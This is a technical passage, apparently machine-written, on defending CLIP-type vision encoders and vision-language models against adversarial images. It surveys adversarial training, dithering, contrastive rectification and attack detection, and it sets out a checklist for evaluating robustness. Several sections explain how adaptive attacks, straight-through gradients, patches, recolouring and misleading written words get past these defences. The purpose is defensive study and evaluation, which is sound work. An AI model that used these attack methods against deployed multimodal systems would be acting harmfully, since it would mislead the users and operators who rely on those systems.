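No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a CLIP-size or DINO-size encoder against several kinds of attack or against attacks bounded by a perceptual distance. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) notes that researchers had not explored training CLIP against several perturbation types. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes attacks on CLIP as changes within a norm ball.

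FARE comes closest to limiting variation at this scale, although its designers did not present it that way. Its loss is the squared distance from the original encoder's clean embedding to the furthest embedding an attack can reach. A low loss guarantees low variation under ℓ_∞ noise. If the loss is 0.25 for a picture, the embeddings of all allowed versions lie within 0.5 of the clean embedding, so no two of them can be more than 1 apart.

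This has not been enough to protect against other attacks. *X-Transfer Attacks* tested adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders with universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image. The encoders resisted ℓ_∞ noise but remained vulnerable to patches and ℓ_2 perturbations. The vulnerability to patches would be expected if no useful expansion function links them to faint noise.

Memory is an obstacle for perceptual training if the distance is computed from the encoder's own activations. A ViT-L/14 has 24 layers and, for a picture 336 pixels wide, 576 patches with 1,024 numbers each. Storing φ(x) therefore takes about 14 million numbers per picture, or 28 megabytes at 16-bit precision. A batch of 32,768 pictures takes over 900 gigabytes, on top of the memory training already uses. Computing the distance with AlexNet avoids most of this, but then the perturbation set depends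 on a small network from 2012.

The computation needed to generate attacks is a serious obstacle mainly for worst-case training. The variation penalty has to search for two altered images instead of one, though a single step for each may be enough, and PAT needs little more computation than ordinary adversarial training.

Missing labels are a harder problem, because PAT and joint training were designed for classifiers and their losses require the correct class. FARE's loss could replace them, but it always pulls the altered picture's embedding back to the original's, so training on strong recolouring would teach the encoder to ignore colour. A perceptual limit is safer than a list of visible attacks, because a caption normally stays true when nobody can see the change.

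These obstacles matter most when training from scratch. Fine-tuning takes so much less compute that a laboratory with enough to run FARE could also replace FARE's ℓ_∞ search with a different attack for each batch. Small warps, JPEG changes and light snow would be a sensible first set because they rarely make a caption false, but recolouring would need a tight limit.

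## Defences applied when the encoder is used

Adversarial training changes an encoder's weights, and some developers can't change them. PaliGemma's language model, for example, learned to work with the outputs of one SigLIP encoder, so changing that encoder could mean retraining the whole system. Such a developer can still alter each picture before encoding it, correct it using the encoder's gradients, combine several versions of it, or reject pictures that look attacked. Most of these steps add little computation. Papers about them often report high robust accuracy, but many of those figures were measured with attacks that weren't designed to get around the defence.

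### Attacks that take the defence into account

Let f be the original system and T the step that the developer adds, so that the deployed system computes f(T(x)). An attacker who doesn't know about T looks for an image x′ that raises the loss L(f(x′), y). This attack can fail because the perturbation may depend on fine detail that T destroys. Even then, an attacker who knows about T may succeed with an adaptive attack, which means searching for an x′ that raises L(f(T(x′)), y).

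Adaptive attacks are easy to get wrong, because T can spoil the gradients that guide the search. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as when a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. According to *REGroup* (2020), the gradients may be very small, missing or noisy.

Suppose T rounds every 8-bit colour value to 0, 128 or 255. Changing a value from 62 to 63 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But changing it from 63 to 65 moves the rounded value from 0 to 128. The rounding stops PGD from finding the weakness, but it also makes some small changes much larger. A tester can get round this with a straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if the rounding changed nothing. If T is random, the tester can average the gradient over many random draws.

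Evaluations have often missed this problem. *MUTEN* (2021) cites the finding that seven of nine defence papers at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, relied on gradient masking. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) describes a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Changing one line of the evaluation code cut the defence's accuracy to 0%.

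One useful check is to let the attacker change every pixel by any amount. Such an attacker can always succeed, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) ran this check on small networks for reading ballots. One network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack, which is a sign of gradient masking.

### Noise, dithering and diffusion

The simplest way to alter a picture before encoding is to add random noise to each colour value. Malik and colleagues did this for LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder, against an attacker who knew the model's weights but not about the noise. Captioning and question-answering scores on attacked pictures rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and scores on clean pictures hardly changed. The noise also raised the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean pictures from 0.53 to 0.71, so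 it undid part of the shift the attack had caused in the features.

The noise still helped against an attack that averaged over random noise draws. However, Malik and colleagues say that this benefit does not extend to fully informed attackers, and they recommend noise only against attackers who don't know it is being used.

Dithering is an old printing technique that represents a picture with few colour levels. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, apply it as follows:

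1. Go through the picture pixel by pixel, row by row.
2. Round each colour value to the nearest of K levels.
3. Spread the rounding error over neighbouring pixels that are still to come.
4. Optionally, blur the result.

With three levels, a value of 100 becomes 128, and the following neighbours together become 28 steps darker to compensate. This roughly preserves the average colour of each area but scrambles the exact pixel pattern that an attack relies on. The method takes only a few operations per colour value.

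Diffusion-based cleaning instead adds noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope that this also removes the attack. This requires at least one pass through a second large network.

Belousov and colleagues compared these methods on a small DINOv2 encoder, with an ℓ_∞ budget of 3/255 and 50 attack steps. They used PGD and SIA, which averages gradients over randomly resized, rotated and otherwise altered copies of the image so that its perturbations survive processing. Neither attack in the table used knowledge of the defence being tested.

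| Step before encoding | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| JPEG compression | 94.6% | 52.7% | 2.8% |
| Diffusion, low noise | 95.5% | 46.3% | 2.2% |
| Diffusion, high noise | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Blur | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% |
| Dithering, three levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| Dithering, three levels, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% |

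JPEG compression seems to restore more than half of the lost accuracy under PGD but is almost useless under SIA. An attacker who merely expects some kind of processing can therefore defeat JPEG compression. Dithering with blur matches high-noise diffusion under SIA and loses much less clean accuracy. It also works for PaliGemma, whose accuracy on open-ended questions fell under SIA from 77.1% to 32.7% without a defence, but only from 69.2% to 62.2% with three-level dithering.

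Belousov and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of SIA that uses the straight-through estimator. It lowered the accuracy of dithering with blur only from 79.6% to 77.3%, and they conclude that the defence is robust even in the worst case. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion because the attack, as they describe it, simulates the rounding but not the blur, although blurring is a fixed formula with an exact gradient. When the attack applied the rounding at every step, it became so weak that even the undefended encoder kept 91.6% accuracy. The stronger version applied the rounding about half the time. An attack that simulated both the rounding and the blur might do far more damage, so 77.3% is only an upper bound on accuracy against an informed attacker.

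### Corrections guided by CLIP's embeddings

A defender can also run PGD in reverse, changing the received picture slightly to undo the attack. An earlier method, Test-Time Counterattack (TTC), searches for a small change that moves the picture's embedding as far as possible from where it is. This may help if an attack has put the embedding in the wrong place, but TTC doesn't specify where the embedding should go. In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) add random sideways steps and momentum so that the search covers more directions. They also acknowledge that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed against them.

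Contrastive Spectral Rectification, or CSR, supplies a destination. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, observed that smoothing away a picture's fine detail hardly moves the CLIP embedding of an ordinary picture, but greatly moves that of an attacked one. CSR uses this difference first to detect an attack and then to correct it:

1. Make a smoothed copy x_low of the picture x, and compute the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
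2. If the similarity is at least 0.85, use the picture unchanged.
3. Otherwise, take three PGD steps to find a change δ, within a budget of 4/255, that raises cos(f(x + δ), f(x_low)) − λ cos(f(x + δ), f(x)).
4. Keep the version with the highest value.

Here f is CLIP's image encoder and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pulls the embedding towards that of the smoothed copy, and the second pushes it away from where the attack put it. CLIP alone takes 3.4 milliseconds per picture on one graphics card. With CSR it takes 4.2 milliseconds for a clean picture and 26.2 for an attacked one. R-TPT, which instead adjusts the text prompts for each picture, takes about 176 milliseconds.

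Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, CSR averaged 58.1% accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 24.5% for TTC. CSR's clean accuracy was 62.9%, 0.7 points below ordinary CLIP's. At 4/255, under a 50-step attack from AutoAttack, CSR scored 66.4% on the six general datasets and TTC scored 0.6%.

CSR's results on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, suggest that these figures overstate its robustness. CSR scored 63.0% on clean pictures and 66.3% under PGD, but accuracy under the strongest attack can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always submit the original picture. Nie and colleagues suggest that the attacked pictures contain clues that help CSR. If so, a better attack would leave those clues out.

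FARE also did surprisingly well. Its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 48.0% to 45.9% at 4/255, whereas FARE-4 lost half its accuracy at that budget when Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked it directly. This is probably because Nie and colleagues created the attacked images using ordinary CLIP, then gave the same images to every defence. They varied the attacker's aim, but defined each aim using the encoder alone, without the correction step.

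CSR may still be useful against attackers who prepare pictures on a public encoder and don't know about the defence. On such pictures at 16/255, it raised Qwen2.5-VL's captioning accuracy from 18% to 57%.

### The multi-resolution defence and its re-evaluation

Using several versions of an image at once might make a classifier harder to fool. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a defence that shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds random shifts and noise, and stacks the copies as extra colour channels. A network classifies the stack, and further classifiers make predictions from its intermediate layers. A voting rule combines their predictions so that an attacker has to fool many layers together.

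With four resolutions, the network's first layer receives 12 channels instead of three, but the picture still needs only one pass, so the extra computation is small. However, the network has to be trained on the stacked input, so developers who can't do any training can't use this defence.

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) traced the defence's apparent robustness to its randomness and voting rule, which masked the gradients. Adaptive attacks that dealt with both were far more successful. The earlier evidence had looked strong because the defence resisted several leading attacks, and because attacks on it produced changes that looked to people like the target class, as attacks on adversarially trained networks often do.

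| Dataset, ℓ_∞ budget 8/255 | Accuracy under the original attacks | Accuracy under adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | About 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | About 14% |

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) showed that a code error in the first version of the re-evaluation allowed changes as large as 160/255, 20 times the budget. He found that the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" when the attacks stayed within the budget. The corrected figures in the table support this, since an undefended network would score about zero, but most of the reported robustness was still lost. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017 under a 20-step attack with the same budget.

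### Detecting attacked pictures

A detector checks whether the encoder's output can be trusted, without changing it. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) compare each picture's CLIP embedding with ten texts, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". They measure these ten similarities on 200 clean pictures and find the combination of similarities that varies most across those pictures. The value of that combination for a new picture is its suspicion score. The detector needs no attacked examples and takes about 9 milliseconds per picture.

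They also tested a simpler detector that measures how far an embedding has moved in the direction typical of attacks. Its score is the chance that it rates a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 89.2% for PGD at 8/255, but only 66.3% for Carlini-Wagner and 66.8% for DeepFool, two attacks that search for a very small ℓ_2 change. These low scores were one reason for using several texts, though pictures attacked with Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool are still the hardest to tell apart from clean ones with individual texts.

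CSR's first step is also a detector, and it scored above 95% on every dataset tested, under PGD at 1/255. Even a good detector can be impractical when attacks are rare. If one upload in 100,000 to a photo-sharing site is an attack, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary pictures would produce about 5,000 false alarms for each attack, which is far too many if the site blocks flagged pictures. With CSR, a false alarm adds only about 22 milliseconds and a small, unnecessary correction.

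*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposes detecting attacks by comparing the confidence of three encoders, two adversarially fine-tuned and one trained only on clean images. The method therefore suits developers who can train additional encoders and run all three on every image.

An attacker who knows about the defence can try to fool the encoder while keeping the suspicion score low. These two aims may conflict, which would make the attack harder, but measuring how much harder requires testing against such an attacker.

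### Why cleaning away noise doesn't stop visible changes

Of these studies, only the one by Nie and colleagues reports results for attacks that are not norm-bounded. They tested an optimised 32-by-32-pixel patch in a corner, covering about 2% of the image, and a recolouring attack that adjusts each colour channel's curve across the whole image.

| Attack | Accuracy with CSR | Accuracy with TTC | Accuracy of ordinary CLIP |
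|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 40.9% | 63.9% |
| Corner patch | 57.3% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 3.7% | 6.4% | 2.2% |

CSR fails against recolouring because the smoothed copy has the wrong colours too, so the correction pulls the embedding towards an equally misleading copy. The patch result is encouraging, but it applies to a patch whose effect smoothing could largely remove. A patch made of large, simple shapes would keep more of its effect after smoothing.

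CSR's smoothing removes most pixel-level noise but leaves a written word easy to read. Its filter has a radius of 40, and the usual formula for such a filter keeps a share exp(−k²/(2 × 40²)) of a pattern that repeats k times across the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, noise that alternates from one pixel to the next repeats 112 times, and the filter keeps about 2% of its strength. Letter strokes 6 pixels wide with gaps of 6 pixels repeat about 19 times, and the filter keeps about 90%. The smoothed picture's embedding should therefore stay close to the original's, so CSR would probably accept the picture as clean.

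Other cleaning methods have the same problem. Dithering preserves large shapes by design, and a diffusion model trained on photographs is unlikely to remove a sign or sticker, because photographs often contain them. Combining resolutions doesn't help if a misleading word is legible at most of them. A generated picture may have no unaltered original to restore, and the misleading object can be its main content. Filtering strong enough to remove that object would also remove what the encoder needs to recognise. A developer with a frozen encoder therefore needs separate protection against visible changes, such as the text-removal methods for misleading words.

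## Judging whether an encoder is robust

A developer who has combined a robust encoder with separate protection against visible changes still has to find out whether the combination works. Many published defences looked robust only because their designers tested them with weak attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned those failures into a checklist. With additions for broader attacks, it suggests this order of work:

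1. Write down the claim and the threat model, and reserve some kinds of attack for the final test.
2. Measure accuracy on clean images.
3. Run each attack at a range of strengths.
4. Extend the search until accuracy stops falling, then try a different search method.
5. Have people label a sample of the attacked images.
6. Repeat the test on several tasks, and measure how far the embedding moves.
7. Score each image by its most harmful attack, and give the sampling error.

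Carlini and colleagues warn against following any such list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item on it.

### The claim and the reserved attacks

A claim is testable only if some experiment could refute it. "Robust to real-world attacks" is too vague to refute, but an experiment could refute "classifies at least 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly when an attacker who knows the weights can shift each pixel by up to two positions". Evaluators should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender can still keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, if it is easy to replace and cannot be worked out from the outputs. A fixed random vector added to every output doesn't meet the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

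Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train on ImageNet-UA's test attacks. Developers also shouldn't use them to choose between versions of an encoder or set a filter's threshold, since these choices also fit the system to the attacks. The test attacks should differ in kind from those used in development. For an encoder developed with noise and warps, a patch or a misleading word is a better test than a slightly different warp. Once the team has changed the encoder in response to the results, those attacks are no longer unforeseen, and the next version needs new ones.

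### Strength and search

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting two curves for each attack instead of reporting a single number. The first shows accuracy against the attack's budget, and the second shows accuracy against the number of steps or queries.

The curve of accuracy against attack budget should continue until accuracy reaches zero, even if people can no longer recognise the images by then. Only budgets that preserve the label should count towards the score. To choose these budgets, the first version of ImageNet-UA set the smallest so that a network trained against the attack stayed within 3 points of the usual 87% accuracy. It set the largest so that either that network's accuracy fell below 25% or the images confused people.

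A plot of accuracy against the number of attack steps shows whether the attack ran long enough. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that accuracy stays the same. For ℓ_∞ attacks of 8/255 with access to the weights, they expect 100 to 1,000 steps to be enough, while attacks without gradients can need more than 100,000 queries.

Even a flat curve can be misleading. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested a CIFAR-10 defence with a reported accuracy of 48.4%, strengthening the attack in stages.

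| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so a tester who relied on the step curve would have stopped at 10%. Unlike PGD, which starts near the original image and moves away, the last attack starts from a distant misclassified image and moves towards the original.

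Attacks that don't use gradients help check for gradient masking. Croce and colleagues describe a RobustBench entry on which Square Attack did much better than the gradient-based attacks. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the network's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

### When the attacked image also fools people

Small norm bounds were supposed to make label checks unnecessary. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that they don't, even for CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ_∞ budget of 8/255. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, then fitted formulas to the loss under attack. For generated images of perfect quality, one formula is

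L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Even reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then current.

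Bartoldson and colleagues examined the images that fooled their best network to find out why some error remains. The network had classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629. The people labelled about 64% correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 7,371 / 9,273, or 79.49%.

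If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the limit that the formulas predict. The match is suggestive, but both numbers are rough. The predicted limit is an extrapolation, and the human accuracy is based on only three people, all members of the research team. These raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so some images were unclear before the attack.

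The corrected score of 79.49% is probably too high, because the team removed invalid images only from the network's errors. An attack may also have changed what an image shows while the network kept its old answer, and the test counts that answer as correct. A tester should draw the sample for human labelling from all attacked images, including those the network apparently got right. The tester should also repeat the check for each new encoder, because the result depends on the network under attack.

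Fazlija and colleagues offer a procedure for recruiting raters. Fifty people each rate 50 real and 50 altered images in about 18 minutes, for a total of around £215. Each rater first takes a colour-vision test and a comprehension test, and six further items check attention. These precautions matter, as only 346 of the 599 people invited were included in the results. The raters judge whether an image looks altered, so checking labels requires asking them what the image shows instead. A vision-language model is far cheaper, but GPT-4's 44% shows why it can't replace people for checking labels.

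### Other tasks and the embedding itself

An encoder that passes on one task can fail on another. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) notes that TeCoA generalises poorly to classification tasks outside its fine-tuning data and lowers performance when used inside a vision-language model. A reasonable minimum set of tests covers ImageNet, two or three classification datasets from other fields, and one task of each other type the product needs, such as captioning or segmentation. For each task, the attack should target the finished system as well as the encoder alone.

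Results should include accuracy before and after the attack, not just the drop. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy than LLaVA on questions about images, but its accuracy was also lower before the attack, so it had less room to fall.

Nobody can test an encoder on every future task, so its embeddings should also be tested directly. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) measures the share of attacked images whose embedding keeps a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original image's embedding. Breakaway risk is a safer measure because raw cosine similarities aren't comparable across encoders. It is the chance that an attacked image ends up closer to some other image than to its original in the embedding space.

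### Average and worst-case scores

In this invented example, an encoder classifies ten photographs correctly before any attack. A tester then runs three attacks on each. A tick means the encoder still gives the right label.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Warp | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
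| Written word | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
| Worst of the three | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 20% |

The encoder's average accuracy across the three attacks is 70%, and its accuracy under the most harmful one is 60%. But an attacker who can try all three on each of the ten photographs succeeds on eight, so the union accuracy is 20%. To calculate this, the tester has to keep the result of each attack on each photograph, because the separate accuracies give only a range. The three error rates, 30%, 40% and 20%, add up to 90%, so the union accuracy could be anywhere from 10%, if no two attacks fooled the encoder on the same photograph, to 60%, if the errors overlapped as much as possible.

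Union accuracy needn't take more computation than the average. After each attack, the tester can drop the images that have already fooled the encoder, as AutoAttack does. In the example, this takes 10 + 7 + 4 = 21 runs instead of 30.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, found a similar gap in real networks. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. A defence's score on each of these 180 attacks is its accuracy divided by that of a ResNet-18 trained against the same attack, expressed as a percentage. The highest average score was 67.76, but no defence scored above 3.30 on its worst attack. Since the ResNet-18's accuracy can't exceed 100%, every defence had an accuracy of at most 3.3% under at least one attack. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have 10% accuracy under every attack, because no attack could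 change its answer.

The lowest score depends heavily on the strongest setting in the suite, so a single excessive budget can determine it. Still, the choice of score changes which defence looks best. The three leaders on the lowest score ranked fourth to sixth on the average. A million extra generated training images raised the average score but hardly affected the lowest one. *Auto-ART* (2026) ranks worst-case robustness to several attacks as the field's most important gap, and attributes this gap partly to the computation needed to run every attack at every strength.

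### Sampling error

A test on n images gives an accuracy p with a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With 1,000 images and 50% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points, so the 95% interval extends about 3.1 points either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images. If people review only 200 attacked images and reject 10% of the labels, the standard error of the rejection rate is about 2.1 points.

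Comparing two encoders on the same images is more precise than comparing them on separate sets. With 1,000 separate images for each, the difference between two accuracies near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If both encoders classify the same 1,000 images and, for 100 of those images, one encoder is right and the other is wrong, the standard error is at most √100 / 1,000, or 1 point.

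These formulas account only for sampling error from the choice of test images. A weak attack can make the measured accuracy 40 points too high, and testing more images won't correct that.

### Upper bounds and certificates

An attack suite tests only some of the changes that the threat model allows. Adding an attack can reveal more errors but can't remove any, so a suite like AutoAttack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The bound may be loose because the search missed a harmful warp, or because the suite included no warps. Random trials are especially poor at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million trials have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it.

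A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, but only for an exactly defined set of changes. *Feature-Space Smoothing* extends certificates to embeddings. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and uses the results to bound how far an attack can move the smoothed embedding. The tests cover the encoders CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, so certification is possible at this scale. But estimating the bound takes 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and Gaussian noise gives guarantees for ℓ_2 balls, which exclude most visible changes.

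Certificates can in principle cover some changes outside norm balls. A rotation is described by a single number, its angle, so a verifier could divide the allowed angles into small intervals and bound the encoder's output over each. A patch of fixed size has a finite number of positions, though the verifier must also bound the effect of every possible colouring. Certification gets harder as more numbers are needed to describe the change. Certificates can't cover "any misleading words that a person might write" or "any generated picture of a dog", because these sets have no exact mathematical description.

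A certificate also covers only the images the tester checked and, as Carlini and colleagues point out, proves nothing about the next image a user submits. A certified answer can still be wrong, as the altered MNIST digits showed.

### Measuring robustness without attacks

Running a full attack suite on every version of an encoder takes so much computation that researchers have looked for substitutes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, proposed one called Structural Gradient Alignment. It rests on the observation that a robust network tends to respond most to the outlines of objects, while a fragile one responds to scattered pixels. The calculation runs as follows:

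1. Take an ordinary image without a label, and treat the model's own answer as correct.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel, and keep only its signs.
3. Turn the signs into a grey picture, and smooth both it and the original.
4. Mark the strongest edges in each, giving two sets of pixels, A and B.
5. Measure their overlap, for example as 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), and average over about ten images.

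Wang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those from 50-step PGD for 38 models in four groups. On average, the two methods ordered a pair of models the same way 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking 14 classifiers took 18 seconds, whereas running AutoAttack on one of them took 5.4 hours for 1,000 images.

Agreement was lower for the models that matter most here, at about 78% for CLIP-type models and 73% for LLaVA-type systems, though only five LLaVA-type systems were tested, giving ten pairs. In one persistent disagreement, PGD ranked a CLIP encoder trained with TeCoA first of seven, while the new measure usually ranked it fifth. An older measure, CLEVER, estimates how quickly a classifier's output can change near an image. It reached 81% on classifiers and CLIP-type models but 43% on LLaVA-type systems, no better than guessing.

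The method has 4,608 settings for smoothing, edge detection and the other steps. Agreement reached 97.8% with the best settings, chosen afterwards, but this is weak evidence of the measure's potential. Five systems can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a search through thousands of settings could match one of those orderings by chance.

A more basic limit is that the reference attacks were all norm-bounded, so high agreement with PGD on pixel noise does not show that the measure predicts resistance to warps, patches or written words. The measure also ranks models without giving an accuracy, so a developer can't use it to decide whether an encoder is good enough to release. Still, it is useful for choosing which of many training checkpoints to attack properly.

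### What leaderboards and system cards report

Public reporting in 2026 still centres on norm bounds. RobustBench has leaderboards for ℓ_∞ attacks, ℓ_2 attacks and common corruptions such as blur, but the corruption leaderboard averages over fixed changes with no attacker. *MultiRobustBench* includes warps and recolouring but covers only CIFAR-10, because running all its attacks on larger images and networks takes too much computation. Tests of vision-language models are often even narrower. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* used only PGD.

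System cards are the documents in which AI companies describe a model's tests and risks. None published in 2026 appears to report how well a model's image encoder withstands optimised warps, recolourings or patches. A buyer who needs that information has to run the tests or get them from the supplier. The most useful things to request are the attack code with all its settings, the exact weights tested, and the results for each image under each attack, which let the buyer compute union accuracy.

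### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Accuracy hardly changes as the budget grows | The search is stuck, often because of gradient masking |
| Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker can change every pixel freely | The attack is faulty or the gradients are useless |
| One large step does more harm than many small ones | A badly chosen step size or a coding error |
| An attack without gradients beats one that uses them | Gradient masking |
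| Doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy | The tester stopped the search too early |
| A randomised defence resists attack even with its random numbers fixed | The attack fails for a reason other than the randomness |
| Accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images | The tester made the attacked images on another model, or the attack left out the defence |
| The defence resists only the attack used in training | The network has fitted that attack |
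| Average accuracy is high but union accuracy is low | Different attacks fool the encoder on different images |
| People reject the labels of many attacked images | The budget is too large, or a generator drew the wrong object |
| Classification holds up but captioning or segmentation collapses | Training protected the class labels but not the rest of the encoder's output, or the attack exploits the layers added for the task |
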